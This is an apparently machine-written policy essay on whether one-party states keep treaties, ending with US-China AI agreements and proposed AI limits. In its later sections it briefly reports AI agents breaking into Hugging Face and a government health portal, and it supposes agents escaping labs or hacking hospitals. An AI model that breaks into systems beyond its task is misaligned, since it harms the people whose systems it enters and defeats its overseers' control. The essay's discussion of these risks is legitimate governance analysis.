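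West German conservatives objected to the states that drafted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as well as to its text. Franz Josef Strauß, then finance minister, threatened to fight the treaty in public. Strauß (1967), in *Letter, Minister Franz J. Strauß to Chancellor Kurt G. Kiesinger*, warned that it would make Germany the object of a "super-cartel of the world powers". He also complained of "American blackmail", so he resented two strong states dictating to a weaker one rather than how the Soviet Union chose its rulers. West Germany signed in November 1969, after Willy Brandt became chancellor.

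American critics were more concerned with communism. The Republican platform of 1964, reproduced by the American Presidency Project, attacked the Democrats for opening a hotline "first with a sworn enemy rather than with a proven friend", and compared their policy to Munich. This complaint about befriending an enemy would apply equally to an enemy with free elections.

Senator Jesse Helms came closest to challenging a treaty because of one-party rule. On 18 May 1988, he asked the Senate to declare the INF Treaty invalid because Gorbachev, who had signed it, was "boss of the Communist Party, nothing more, nothing less" (Los Angeles Times, *Helms' Bid to Nullify INF Pact Is Blocked*, 1988). He argued that this was like the chairmen of the Democratic and Republican national committees signing for the United States. The Senate set his motion aside 91 to 6 and approved the treaty nine days later.

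Helms objected to Gorbachev's authority to sign the treaty, not to a one-party state's capacity to make treaties, and his objection would not have applied if the Soviet foreign minister had signed instead. The objection was legally weak. Under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention, a person can sign for a state if the states concerned have in practice treated him as its representative, and the Soviet Union ratified the treaty anyway. But Helms had noticed that in a one-party state the people who hold government office may not hold power, which gave a senator who wanted the missiles destroyed a reason to prefer Gorbachev's signature.

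The rarity of this objection is only weak evidence that the Soviet Union had a legitimate role in writing the agreements. Governments that needed Soviet compliance had good reason not to object, and Soviet citizens could not have objected safely.

### Why some promises held

In 1989 the Soviet leadership was destroying missiles in front of American inspectors while secretly developing anthrax weapons, so its form of government alone cannot explain why it kept one agreement and broke another. One difference was how easily other countries could detect a breach. The test ban and the Montreal Protocol had no inspectors, but breaches of either released traces into the atmosphere, where others could measure them. A laboratory growing anthrax looks from outside much like one making vaccines, and leaves no trace unless there is an accident.

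The agreements also differed in how much a government could gain by cheating. Neither superpower would have gained much by cutting the hotline, so both kept it through crises without verification. The biological weapons ban also served a shared interest, since both were safer if neither had such weapons, but each could imagine being safer still if it alone had them. Verification matters most for treaties like this, which both sides want but either might think it could gain by breaking.

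Inspections may appear to work partly because governments accept them more readily when they already intend to comply. Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending and improve relations with the West, and he might have destroyed the missiles without anyone watching. The CFC-11 case is better evidence that detection changes behaviour, because emissions fell soon after outsiders exposed them, although a campaign against pollution was already under way in China and may have contributed.

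One-party rule did affect how long a secret could last. In March 1968 about 6,000 sheep died in Utah near an American army base that had been testing nerve gas from an aircraft. The army denied responsibility, but within days a senator had released evidence of the test, and the scandal helped turn Congress and the public against such weapons. The official story about the deaths in Sverdlovsk lasted for more than a decade because doctors, reporters and bereaved families could not safely question it. An elected government can also keep a military secret, as South Africa's did. But a democracy that makes an agreement with a one-party state is less likely to hear about a breach from people inside that state, so it needs more ways of detecting one itself.

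## Whether one-party states keep agreements as well as democracies

The Soviet Union kept some agreements and secretly broke others, so its record does not show whether one-party states in general are worse partners than democracies. To find out, political scientists have compared many countries over long periods. Most of their data concern trade, alliances and military threats, because governments have made too few arms treaties for researchers to learn much about them from statistics.

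### Why elections might matter

An elected leader who breaks a public promise may lose the next election. Political scientists call the domestic penalty for breaking a commitment an "audience cost", an idea James Fearon developed in 1994. A free press also makes secret cheating harder, and independent courts can sometimes make a government obey a treaty that has become part of domestic law. Policy may also be steadier, because a new president inherits the same legislature and civil service and needs support from many of the same voters.

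None of these is certain to work. Voters may reward a leader for leaving an unpopular treaty, and courts often refuse to interfere in foreign policy. Frequent elections also mean frequent changes of government, while an autocrat who expects to rule for thirty years has longer to benefit from a reputation for honesty.

### Trade agreements

Mansfield, Milner and Rosendorff (2002) argue in *Why Democracies Cooperate More* that trade agreements help elected leaders keep their jobs. When prices rise, voters cannot tell whether the cause is the world economy or tariffs their government raised to please a favoured industry, so they may vote out a leader who did nothing wrong. If the government has signed a trade agreement, its partners will complain loudly when it raises tariffs, and their silence suggests that it has not. An autocrat who stays in office however people vote gains less from reassuring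 voters.

They tested the argument on 223,568 observations, each covering one pair of countries in one year between 1951 and 1992. After controlling for wealth, distance, alliances and other factors, they estimated that two highly democratic countries had about a 0.57 per cent chance of entering a preferential trade agreement together in a given year, compared with 0.28 per cent for a democracy and an autocracy and 0.13 per cent for two autocracies. The pattern remained when they allowed for the fact that communist countries with planned economies rarely joined such agreements.

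This is good evidence that democracies sign more trade agreements, but it does not show that they keep them better. The theory is also open to question. In *Political Regimes and International Trade*, Dai (2002) re-examined an earlier model by the same three political scientists and found that whether two democracies agree to lower trade barriers depends on what their decision-makers want. Among democratic members of the world trade system between 1980 and 2003, those with majoritarian elections broke its rules more often than those with proportional elections.

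### Broken alliances

Alliances test more directly whether states keep promises, because a war shows whether a state will fight for its ally. Earlier researchers had concluded that allies joined in only about 25 per cent of the time. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000) checked what each treaty required and found that allies kept their commitments 74.5 per cent of the time. Italy, for example, stayed out of the war that its allies Germany and Austria-Hungary began in 1914, but it had promised to help them only if someone attacked them without provocation.

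In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), the political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds examined which states broke the other quarter of these promises. She found that undemocratic states were more likely to break them than democracies, and major powers more likely than smaller states. She suggested that undemocratic states and major powers face milder consequences for breaking their word. The finding about major powers applies to the United States as much as to China.

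Changes of leader also seem to affect whether states keep their agreements. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied alliances between two states from 1919 to 2001. Undemocratic states were more likely to end an alliance early after a leader with a different base of support took power. Iran, for instance, cancelled its defence agreement with the United States after its 1979 revolution. In democracies, such a change had no effect on the chance of an early exit.

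One-party states may be an exception to this pattern, because a new leader usually depends on the same party as the old one. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, a year after he agreed to the Partial Test Ban Treaty, and his successors kept to the treaty.

Democracies may also seem more reliable because of where they are. A country with hostile neighbours tends to build a large army and concentrate power, which makes democracy less likely, and the same threats may also affect whether it can honour its alliances. Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Why Democracies Aren’t More Reliable Alliance Partners*, argue that democracies are no more reliable than other states after accounting for these threats. If they are right, Canada's record as an ally is due more to its safe location than to its being a democracy.

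### One-party rule and personal rule

Most of these studies group all undemocratic states together. The political scientist Jessica Weeks thought this hid an important difference, since autocrats seldom have to fear voters but often have to fear their colleagues. To remove a leader, senior officials must be able to talk without the secret police reporting them, and they must expect to keep their jobs afterwards. Khrushchev did not control the KGB, the Soviet security service, so he did not learn of the plot against him, and nearly all the top officials kept their jobs when he fell. In North Korea, by contrast, Kim Il Sung repeatedly purged the elite and gave high offices to his relatives.

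Weeks tested this with data on military disputes from 1946 to 1999. She assumed that if a threat is credible, the other side will be less likely to respond with force of its own. Her estimates of how often it would do so were:

| Who made the threat | Chance that the target responded with force |
|---|---|
| Established democracies | about 27% |
| One-party regimes | about 27% |
| Military regimes | about 37% |
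| New democracies | 44% |
| Personal dictatorships | 48% |

One-party regimes therefore did as well as democracies and much better than personal dictatorships. But this evidence is about threats, and other scholars have objected that many disputes in the data did not involve a clear demand that the target could accept or refuse. The reasoning also applies only partly to treaties. Colleagues can punish a leader for backing down in a public crisis, but if he breaks a treaty in secret, they may have helped him do it. For example, many of the people who knew about the Soviet anthrax programme were running it.

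Ordinary citizens in one-party states may also care about broken promises. *Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime* (2020) reports survey experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults. Participants disapproved when their government failed to carry out threats and commitments, partly because they worried about China's reputation. It is less clear what citizens could do about a broken promise, since they cannot vote the government out.

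In *Making It Personal*, Way and Weeks (2014) applied the distinction to nuclear weapons. Earlier studies had found that a country's form of government had little or no effect on whether it tried to build them. Way and Weeks found that personal dictatorships were substantially more likely to try than other regimes, including one-party ones. They argue that a personal dictator often fears his own generals, so he would rather pay scientists to build a bomb than make the army strong enough to defend him. Fewer people around him can also object to the cost.

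A state that seeks nuclear weapons breaks an agreement only if it has promised not to seek them. Saddam Hussein's Iraq and Muammar Gaddafi's Libya had made that promise by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and both ran secret weapons programmes while they were members. In these two cases, personal rule coincided with treaty-breaking.

### Why a good record can mislead

States tend to join the treaties they expect to keep. Suppose Veldania, a one-party state, signs ten treaties, each banning something it never wanted to do, and keeps them all. A neighbouring democracy signs the same ten and ten more demanding ones, and keeps seventeen of the twenty. Veldania's compliance rate is 100 per cent and the democracy's is 85 per cent, but only the democracy has given up anything to keep a promise. Compliance rates may make undemocratic states in general look more reliable than they are if, as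 Mansfield and colleagues found for trade, these states sign fewer agreements.

The same problem affects attempts to measure what a treaty achieves. Jana von Stein argued that a treaty restricting currency controls mainly attracted governments that already intended to follow it. In their reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Simmons and Hopkins accepted that this bias was real. They compared governments that had signed with similar ones that had not, and concluded that the treaty still made a difference.

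Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu did something similar for the NPT in 2016. They estimated how inclined each state was to join treaties of this kind, to separate that inclination from the effect of joining, and found that members were still less likely to seek nuclear weapons. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, summarises two reasons they gave: the treaty gives states information about one another's programmes, and it affects politics inside each country. But Fuhrmann and Lupu also summarised 13 statistical studies of the treaty, and CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* notes that the studies' results vary and questions whether statistics can establish the treaty's effect at all. Almost every country has joined, and the few that stayed out, such as India, Pakistan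 and Israel, had unusual reasons to want nuclear weapons.

Keeping an agreement is also not always good. The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg argued in a 2020 article, *Authoritarian International Law?*, that authoritarian governments increasingly use international law to help each other stay in power. His examples include the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose members, including China and Russia, have promised to cooperate against "terrorism, separatism and extremism". Governments can use this promise to pursue critics who have fled abroad, and returning those critics to prison would count as compliance.

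### Inspections that reveal too much

Inspection could help if one-party states are harder to trust in secret matters, but states often refuse it. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Inspectors have to see enough to know whether a state is complying, but what they see may also help an enemy attack it. Suppose a state hides twenty missiles among two hundred tunnels. A rival's inspector who opens every tunnel can confirm that there are only twenty, but her government then knows which tunnels to bomb. If she opens only five, the missiles stay safe, but she can't rule out another twenty. When no level of inspection is enough for one side and safe for the other, both will keep arming even though they would prefer a deal.

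Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the arms races between the two world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after 1991. They estimate that these cases account for almost 40 per cent of all arming worldwide in the past two centuries. Iraq shows that the fear can be reasonable. United Nations inspectors needed access to sites connected with Saddam Hussein's security forces, and in 1999 American officials acknowledged that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on those forces.

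The trade-off is probably sharper for a one-party state. Budgets, congressional hearings and newspapers already disclose much of what an inspector would learn about the American armed forces, so an inspection reveals relatively little that is new. In a closed country an inspection reveals more, and the other side also needs it more. China, for example, long kept the size and location of its nuclear force secret, partly because the force was small enough that an enemy could hope to destroy it. A government's refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence that it plans to cheat.

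Measures such as counting missiles as they leave a factory can reduce the problem, but they only work for weapons that must pass through a place inspectors can watch.

### When democracies leave

A democracy can also deprive its partner of an agreement's benefits by lawfully leaving it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against missiles, so that each country would remain vulnerable to retaliation and have less reason to strike first. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), the aims of President Nixon's government in negotiating the treaty included both stability and an advantage for the United States. By 2001 President George W. Bush thought the treaty stopped his country from defending itself against states such as North Korea. He gave Russia the six months' notice the treaty required, and the United States left in June 2002.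 Thirty-two members of Congress sued to stop him, but a federal court dismissed their case.

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 shows a different weakness. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and close inspection in return for relief from sanctions. President Obama did not submit the deal to the Senate as a treaty, and his government called it a set of political commitments. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but in May 2018 President Trump withdrew and restored American sanctions, as he had promised voters. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. China, also a party to the deal, did not withdraw.

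In both cases the United States changed course after the other party won the presidency, and neither Congress nor the courts prevented it. This is some evidence against the idea that a democracy's policy survives a change of leader, but Leeds and colleagues' finding was about the average alliance, and two decisions by one country cannot overturn it. Bush did not violate the ABM Treaty, because he used its exit clause, but Russian planners still lost the limits they had relied on.

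New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but promised to stay within the limits. The treaty allowed one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. Neither of its members was a one-party state. China has refused to join such limits, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller.

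### One-party states and China under Xi

The studies suggest that democracies join more agreements and may keep them somewhat more often, but that one-party states differ less from democracies than from personal dictatorships. None of them measures how well one-party states in particular keep arms treaties. A one-party state seems likely to keep an agreement about as well as a democracy if the agreement continues to serve the state's interests and others can detect a breach.

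Agreements that limit the party's control at home give less reason for confidence. In the Sino-British Joint Declaration of 1984, China promised that Hong Kong would keep its freedoms of speech, press and assembly for fifty years after 1997. In 2020, after huge protests in the city, Beijing imposed a national security law, and the authorities have used it to jail opposition politicians and newspaper editors. Britain declared the following year that China was in continuing breach of the treaty. China denies this and says Hong Kong is an internal matter.

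The more favourable evidence also comes from a time when Chinese leaders had less personal power. Weeks's data end in 1999, when Jiang Zemin shared power with other senior figures and the Party was developing rules for replacing its leaders. Xi Jinping has since taken a third term and filled the Party's highest body with allies. By the end of January 2026 he had removed or placed under investigation five of the six other members appointed in 2022 to the commission that commands the armed forces. Weeks argues that a leader who controls appointments and the security forces has less to fear from his colleagues if he breaks his word.

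China still differs greatly from Gaddafi's Libya. It has a large, well-organised party and a professional civil service, and Xi may care about his country's reputation even if no one threatens to remove him. He can also order officials to carry out an agreement that a weaker leader could not enforce. Way and Weeks's finding does not apply directly to China, because it already has nuclear weapons. But China now resembles the one-party regimes in Weeks's data less than it did, so there is less reason to expect it to behave like them.

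Succession is a further risk, because Xi turned 73 in June 2026 and has no obvious successor. If the next leader comes from Xi's part of the Party, he will probably have similar reasons to keep Xi's agreements. If he takes power by defeating Xi's allies, Leeds and colleagues' findings suggest that those agreements will be less secure.

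## AI agreements that democracies and one-party states have made together

Democracies and one-party states have issued joint statements about the dangers of AI and opened channels for discussing them, but by December 2026 they had not agreed on any binding limit on AI development. China's existing AI agreements require so little that any successor to Xi would find them easy to keep.

A statement records a view that governments share. A channel lets their officials contact one another but leaves each government to decide what to report. A binding duty, such as those in the 1963 test ban, requires a state under international law to act or refrain from acting. Only one of the main AI texts creates binding duties, and no one-party state helped write it.

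| Text | Who wrote it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union | Nothing binding |
| UN resolution on safe AI, March 2024 | The United States, with China among the co-sponsors | Nothing binding |
| UN resolution on helping poorer countries use AI, July 2024 | China, with the United States among the co-sponsors | Nothing binding |
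| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | 57 states, none of them a one-party state, and the European Union | Binding duties for states that ratify it |
| US-China statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | The two presidents | Nothing binding |
| UN resolution creating a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue, August 2025 | UN members, by consensus | The UN must run both, but states need not follow their advice |
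| US-China agreement, September 2026 | The two governments | A dialogue and a channel for incidents |

### Bletchley and the United Nations

Britain invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The governments there declared that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either deliberately or by accident. They resolved to study the risks together and to develop their own policies, which might differ with national circumstances. A government could therefore decline to adopt new rules without contradicting the declaration.

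On the second day, a smaller group that included the United States, Japan and Singapore agreed with leading AI companies on a voluntary plan for testing new models before release. China, which had helped write the general principles, was not part of this group.

In 2024, the United States and China co-sponsored each other's United Nations resolutions on AI. The American resolution called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. Human Rights Watch had reported in 2020 that police in Xinjiang used a data-analysis program to select Muslims for detention, but the resolution gave nobody the power to investigate such a program, so China risked little by endorsing it. China's resolution called for a "non-discriminatory business environment" in AI. The United States co-sponsored it but kept its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which are hard to reconcile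 with that language. Both resolutions exclude military uses.

The scientific panel that the General Assembly created in 2025 has 40 members, who serve as individuals, not as government delegates. No more than two may share a nationality. They summarise research on AI's risks and benefits for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to all UN members. The founding resolution set the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and called for a summary of the discussion by its chairs rather than a negotiated text, so the meeting cannot commit governments to anything.

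### The first US-China talks

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to regard the talks mainly as a way to steady relations, while the United States cared more about managing specific risks. This difference could affect how long such talks last. In August 2022, China suspended climate talks with the United States over an unrelated dispute about a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives.

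In November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the agreement of September 2026, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The understanding was narrow. Neither president promised to keep AI out of attack-warning systems, and a leader who relies on a mistaken warning could start a nuclear war while in full control of the decision. The presidents also arranged no way to check compliance.

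Asia Society reports that the Geneva channel did not survive the change of American administration, so in this case an election in the democracy interrupted the arrangement, while the one-party state kept the same leader.

### The agreement of September 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026, when they agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first round took place that September during trade negotiations in the United States, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). American negotiators also proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security, as Stan explains in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident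 channel* (2026).

Xi visited Washington later that month. According to the Chinese account of his talks with Trump, reported in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), he said the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Each government then published a summary of the results. The two summaries, quoted side by side in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost sentence for sentence. Both describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for incidents. But the White House said the two countries had "established" the dialogue, with the next exchange "by" November, while China's State Council said they had agreed to establish it and would hold the next exchange "in" November.

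The most visible difference between the two texts is what they call the technology. Trump dislikes the word "artificial", which he thinks implies that the technology is fake, so the American text refers to "super intelligence" or "SI". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use this term, but the Chinese text refers to AI throughout. When reporters asked about this, China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* notes that China neither confirmed nor denied Trump's claim that Xi liked the new name.

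AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. The wording probably doesn't matter as long as both governments mean AI in general. But a later American official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident could argue that the system involved was not superintelligent, so the channel did not cover it. Two governments that expect to rely on a text in a crisis should agree on what its main term means.

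The United States and China have not settled what an "incident" is. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. By contrast, the 1986 nuclear accident convention lists the facts that a state must report.

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks online by itself, and the agent breaks into the computers of a Chinese hospital. The channel would help only if several other things happened first:

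1. The company notices the break-in and reports it to the American government.
2. American officials judge it serious enough to tell China.
3. Someone in Beijing with enough technical knowledge receives the message and passes it on quickly.
4. Chinese leaders believe that the break-in was an accident.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that the United States and China would both need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for notifying each other. AI agents have already caused such incidents. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise in 2026, and Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

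The fourth step may be the hardest. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks it is unclear how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way. A call from Washington would be some evidence of an accident, but an attacker could make the same call. Chinese officials would probably want to see technical records, and the company might not want to give them to a rival.

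American officials quickly stressed that they had conceded little. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump told reporters that the United States was at least a year ahead and would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

### What happened in November

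IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* reports that US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on 10 November 2026 that the United States and China had held technical-level talks on AI safeguards but had nothing to announce. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said earlier that month that he expected the two governments to compare methods of testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, but he described the agreement in two ways. One description, which appears in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, was that humans should take part in "any military decisions"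 that AI makes. The other was that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first would cover a drone choosing one target among many, while the second might not.

China's account was vaguer. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control", without mentioning the armed forces. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the understanding Bessent described. A spoken agreement can bind states under international law if they intend it to, but it is hard to show what two leaders intended when only one side has described the promise. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds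 that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

The Shenzhen understanding covers more than the 2024 Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But it has weaker official backing, because both governments put the Lima point in their official accounts.

Trump also said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimal safeguards. HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ* ("Trump") reports that when asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they had not gone into definitions.

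It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. Officials had talked before the summit and the leaders discussed AI when they met, which might count as that exchange. But neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the dialogue or the opening of the incident channel.

### China's proposals and the European convention

China has also proposed its own global arrangements. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 states that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", and opposes drawing "ideological lines" to keep others from developing it. This is the English School's pluralist view, and it also serves China's interests as a one-party state facing export controls.

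In July 2025 China added a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which calls for shared infrastructure, common technical standards and cooperation on safety, with the United Nations as the main forum. At the same time, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China suggested Shanghai for its headquarters. Neither document limits what anyone may build.

An official said in July 2026 that China was carrying out both plans (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, 2026). That month China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, according to Asia Times (2026). The partnerships show that many governments want Chinese help with AI, but not that they would accept rules from an organisation based in Shanghai.

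The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, took the opposite approach. Its AI convention requires members to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The states that drafted it included Azerbaijan, whose elections are not free, and the Holy See, an absolute monarchy. China took no part in the drafting. Once the convention is in force, its members may invite China to join, but only if they all agree.

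Even these binding duties place few limits on the development of AI. The convention does not cover national defence, lets members exempt activities that protect national security, and mostly excludes research on systems not yet in use. A government could ratify it and still let its companies train models of any size.

### Objections to one-party authors

A few politicians have objected to making AI rules with China because of how it is governed. Before the Bletchley summit, Liz Truss, a former British prime minister, asked Rishi Sunak to withdraw China's invitation, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. Sunak replied that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power. Bull had given the same reason for including the Soviet Union in arms control. In Paris in February 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance warned other governments against partnerships with authoritarian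 regimes, though he mostly meant buying their technology. China signed that summit's statement, but the United States and Britain did not.

The clearest objection by a government came in February 2026, when the UN General Assembly appointed the members of the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegate said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. The panel only summarises research and has no such authority, but the objection concerned the character of the other governments as well as the text.

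Seven months later the same administration agreed to a dialogue with Xi. The two decisions are consistent if its objection is to being outvoted, because neither country can be outvoted in talks between two. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that the elected president refused common rules at the November summit. Xi's enthusiasm for cooperation is not strong evidence that he would accept limits on Chinese companies, since a country that is behind has the most to gain from rules that slow the country ahead. But nobody has tested this by making him a specific proposal.

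## Whether a one-party state can legitimately co-author limits on AI development

Even before anyone proposes a binding limit on AI development to China, it is possible to ask which limits a democracy and a one-party state could rightly write together. Five kinds of rule cover most of what governments and researchers have suggested:

- a duty to warn other countries of dangerous AI incidents;
- a duty to keep humans in control of launching nuclear weapons;
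- a ceiling on training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, with inspections;
- a joint halt to AI systems that develop better AI systems;
- rules on what AI systems may say.

Rawls and Bull died before anyone proposed such limits, and the other philosophers discussed so far were mostly writing about trade, climate, debt or human rights. The verdicts in this table are therefore inferences from their arguments about other agreements, and the philosophers themselves might not have agreed with these verdicts. The table also assumes that China is not a decent people, as the evidence from Xinjiang suggests.

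| Rule | Rawls | Cosmopolitans | English School pluralists | Writers who judge the rule itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Accept as a *modus vivendi* | Accept | Accept | Accept, and publish what is safe to publish |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Accept as a *modus vivendi* | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Compute ceiling with inspections | Accept as a *modus vivendi* | Accept the ceiling, but not a privileged role for China | Accept, with the great powers in charge | Amend to give other countries a say |
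| Halt to AI that develops AI | Accept if each side can detect cheating | Amend to protect researchers | Accept if each state polices its own researchers | Amend to allow outside review |
| Rules on AI speech | Refuse, except for narrow dangers | Refuse, except for narrow dangers | Leave to each state, except for narrow dangers | Refuse, except for narrow dangers |

The first two rules are the easiest to justify. An AI agent that escapes from a laboratory in China or the United States could damage hospitals in the other country, so people in both gain from a prompt warning. The duty to warn falls on officials and a few companies. The launch rule binds even fewer people, since it limits only what political leaders and generals may hand over to a machine. Neither rule gives the Communist Party new power over Chinese citizens.

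For the other three, it helps to ask whether a rule limits a danger that people in both countries share or regulates how a government treats its own people. None of the four positions draws exactly this distinction, but each has a reason to. Rawls, the pluralists and Stilz all wanted to protect self-government, and cosmopolitans worry about rulers who speak for people who cannot challenge them. A rule that only stops people from endangering their neighbours, like Veldania's test ban, takes away nothing they had a right to do, so it matters less that some of them never chose the officials who wrote it. Their lack of choice matters a great deal when a rule decides what they may read.

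### Speech and research

Rules on what AI may say look like the clearest case for refusing to write limits jointly with a one-party state. China's 2023 regulations on generative AI require companies to uphold "core socialist values". In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked several models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused to answer 36 per cent of them, while OpenAI's GPT refused fewer than 3 per cent. If Chinese officials helped write a common standard for AI speech, American companies might have to apply some of the same restrictions.

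Rawls left freedom of expression off his list of human rights, so he could say little against the Chinese regulation itself. But a liberal people could not adopt it without violating its own citizens' liberties. Cosmopolitans would condemn it in both countries. A pluralist would let each state regulate its own chatbots and see no need for a common rule.

But some rules about speech limit a shared danger. Suppose the two governments agreed that no AI system may explain how to make a virus more contagious. The rule would protect people in Wuhan and Chicago equally, and Chinese virologists could help draft it. The rule could be acceptable under all four positions if the list of forbidden topics were short and exact. But if the drafters added "extremism", the word that China and its partners in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation already use against critics, the rule would cover a website like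 Ilham Tohti's.

The joint halt raises the opposite difficulty, because it addresses a shared danger but enforcing it could be intrusive. The fear is that AI systems will soon build their own successors faster than people can check them. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed a letter about this, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

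A government can count chips in a data centre, but a better training method may begin as a few lines of code on a researcher's laptop, so enforcing a full halt means monitoring researchers as well as machines. A Chinese researcher could not safely expose a secret project, just as Soviet doctors in Sverdlovsk could not safely question the official account of the anthrax deaths. Officials who question her about forbidden research may also want to know her views on the Party.

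Weaker versions of the rule need less of this. For example, a government could require human approval before a system improves itself, or make companies wait before using a new model to build the next one. A cosmopolitan could accept these more readily, but they are also easier to evade because approval can become a formality.

### A draft treaty with the United States and China in charge

A detailed example of the third and fourth rules comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the risk of human extinction from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe, possibly for decades. An earlier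 text, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a similar moratorium, based partly on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The MIRI draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that. Runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations need permission, and smaller ones do not. The coalition would also monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000. At half their top speed, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one, so an unmonitored group could hardly break the ban by accident.

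None of the philosophers has discussed this draft, so what follows extends their arguments to its clauses.

The ceiling could be compatible with all four positions if the danger is real, because nobody has a right to build something that may kill everyone else. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 per cent. Someone who thinks it is closer to one in a million will think the treaty gives up valuable technology and prevents very little. On that view, the institution would have a weak claim to rule by Buchanan and Keohane's standard of comparative benefit. A milder rule might also be enough. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that rules can constrain how companies develop and release frontier AI in ways that others can verify and independently audit.

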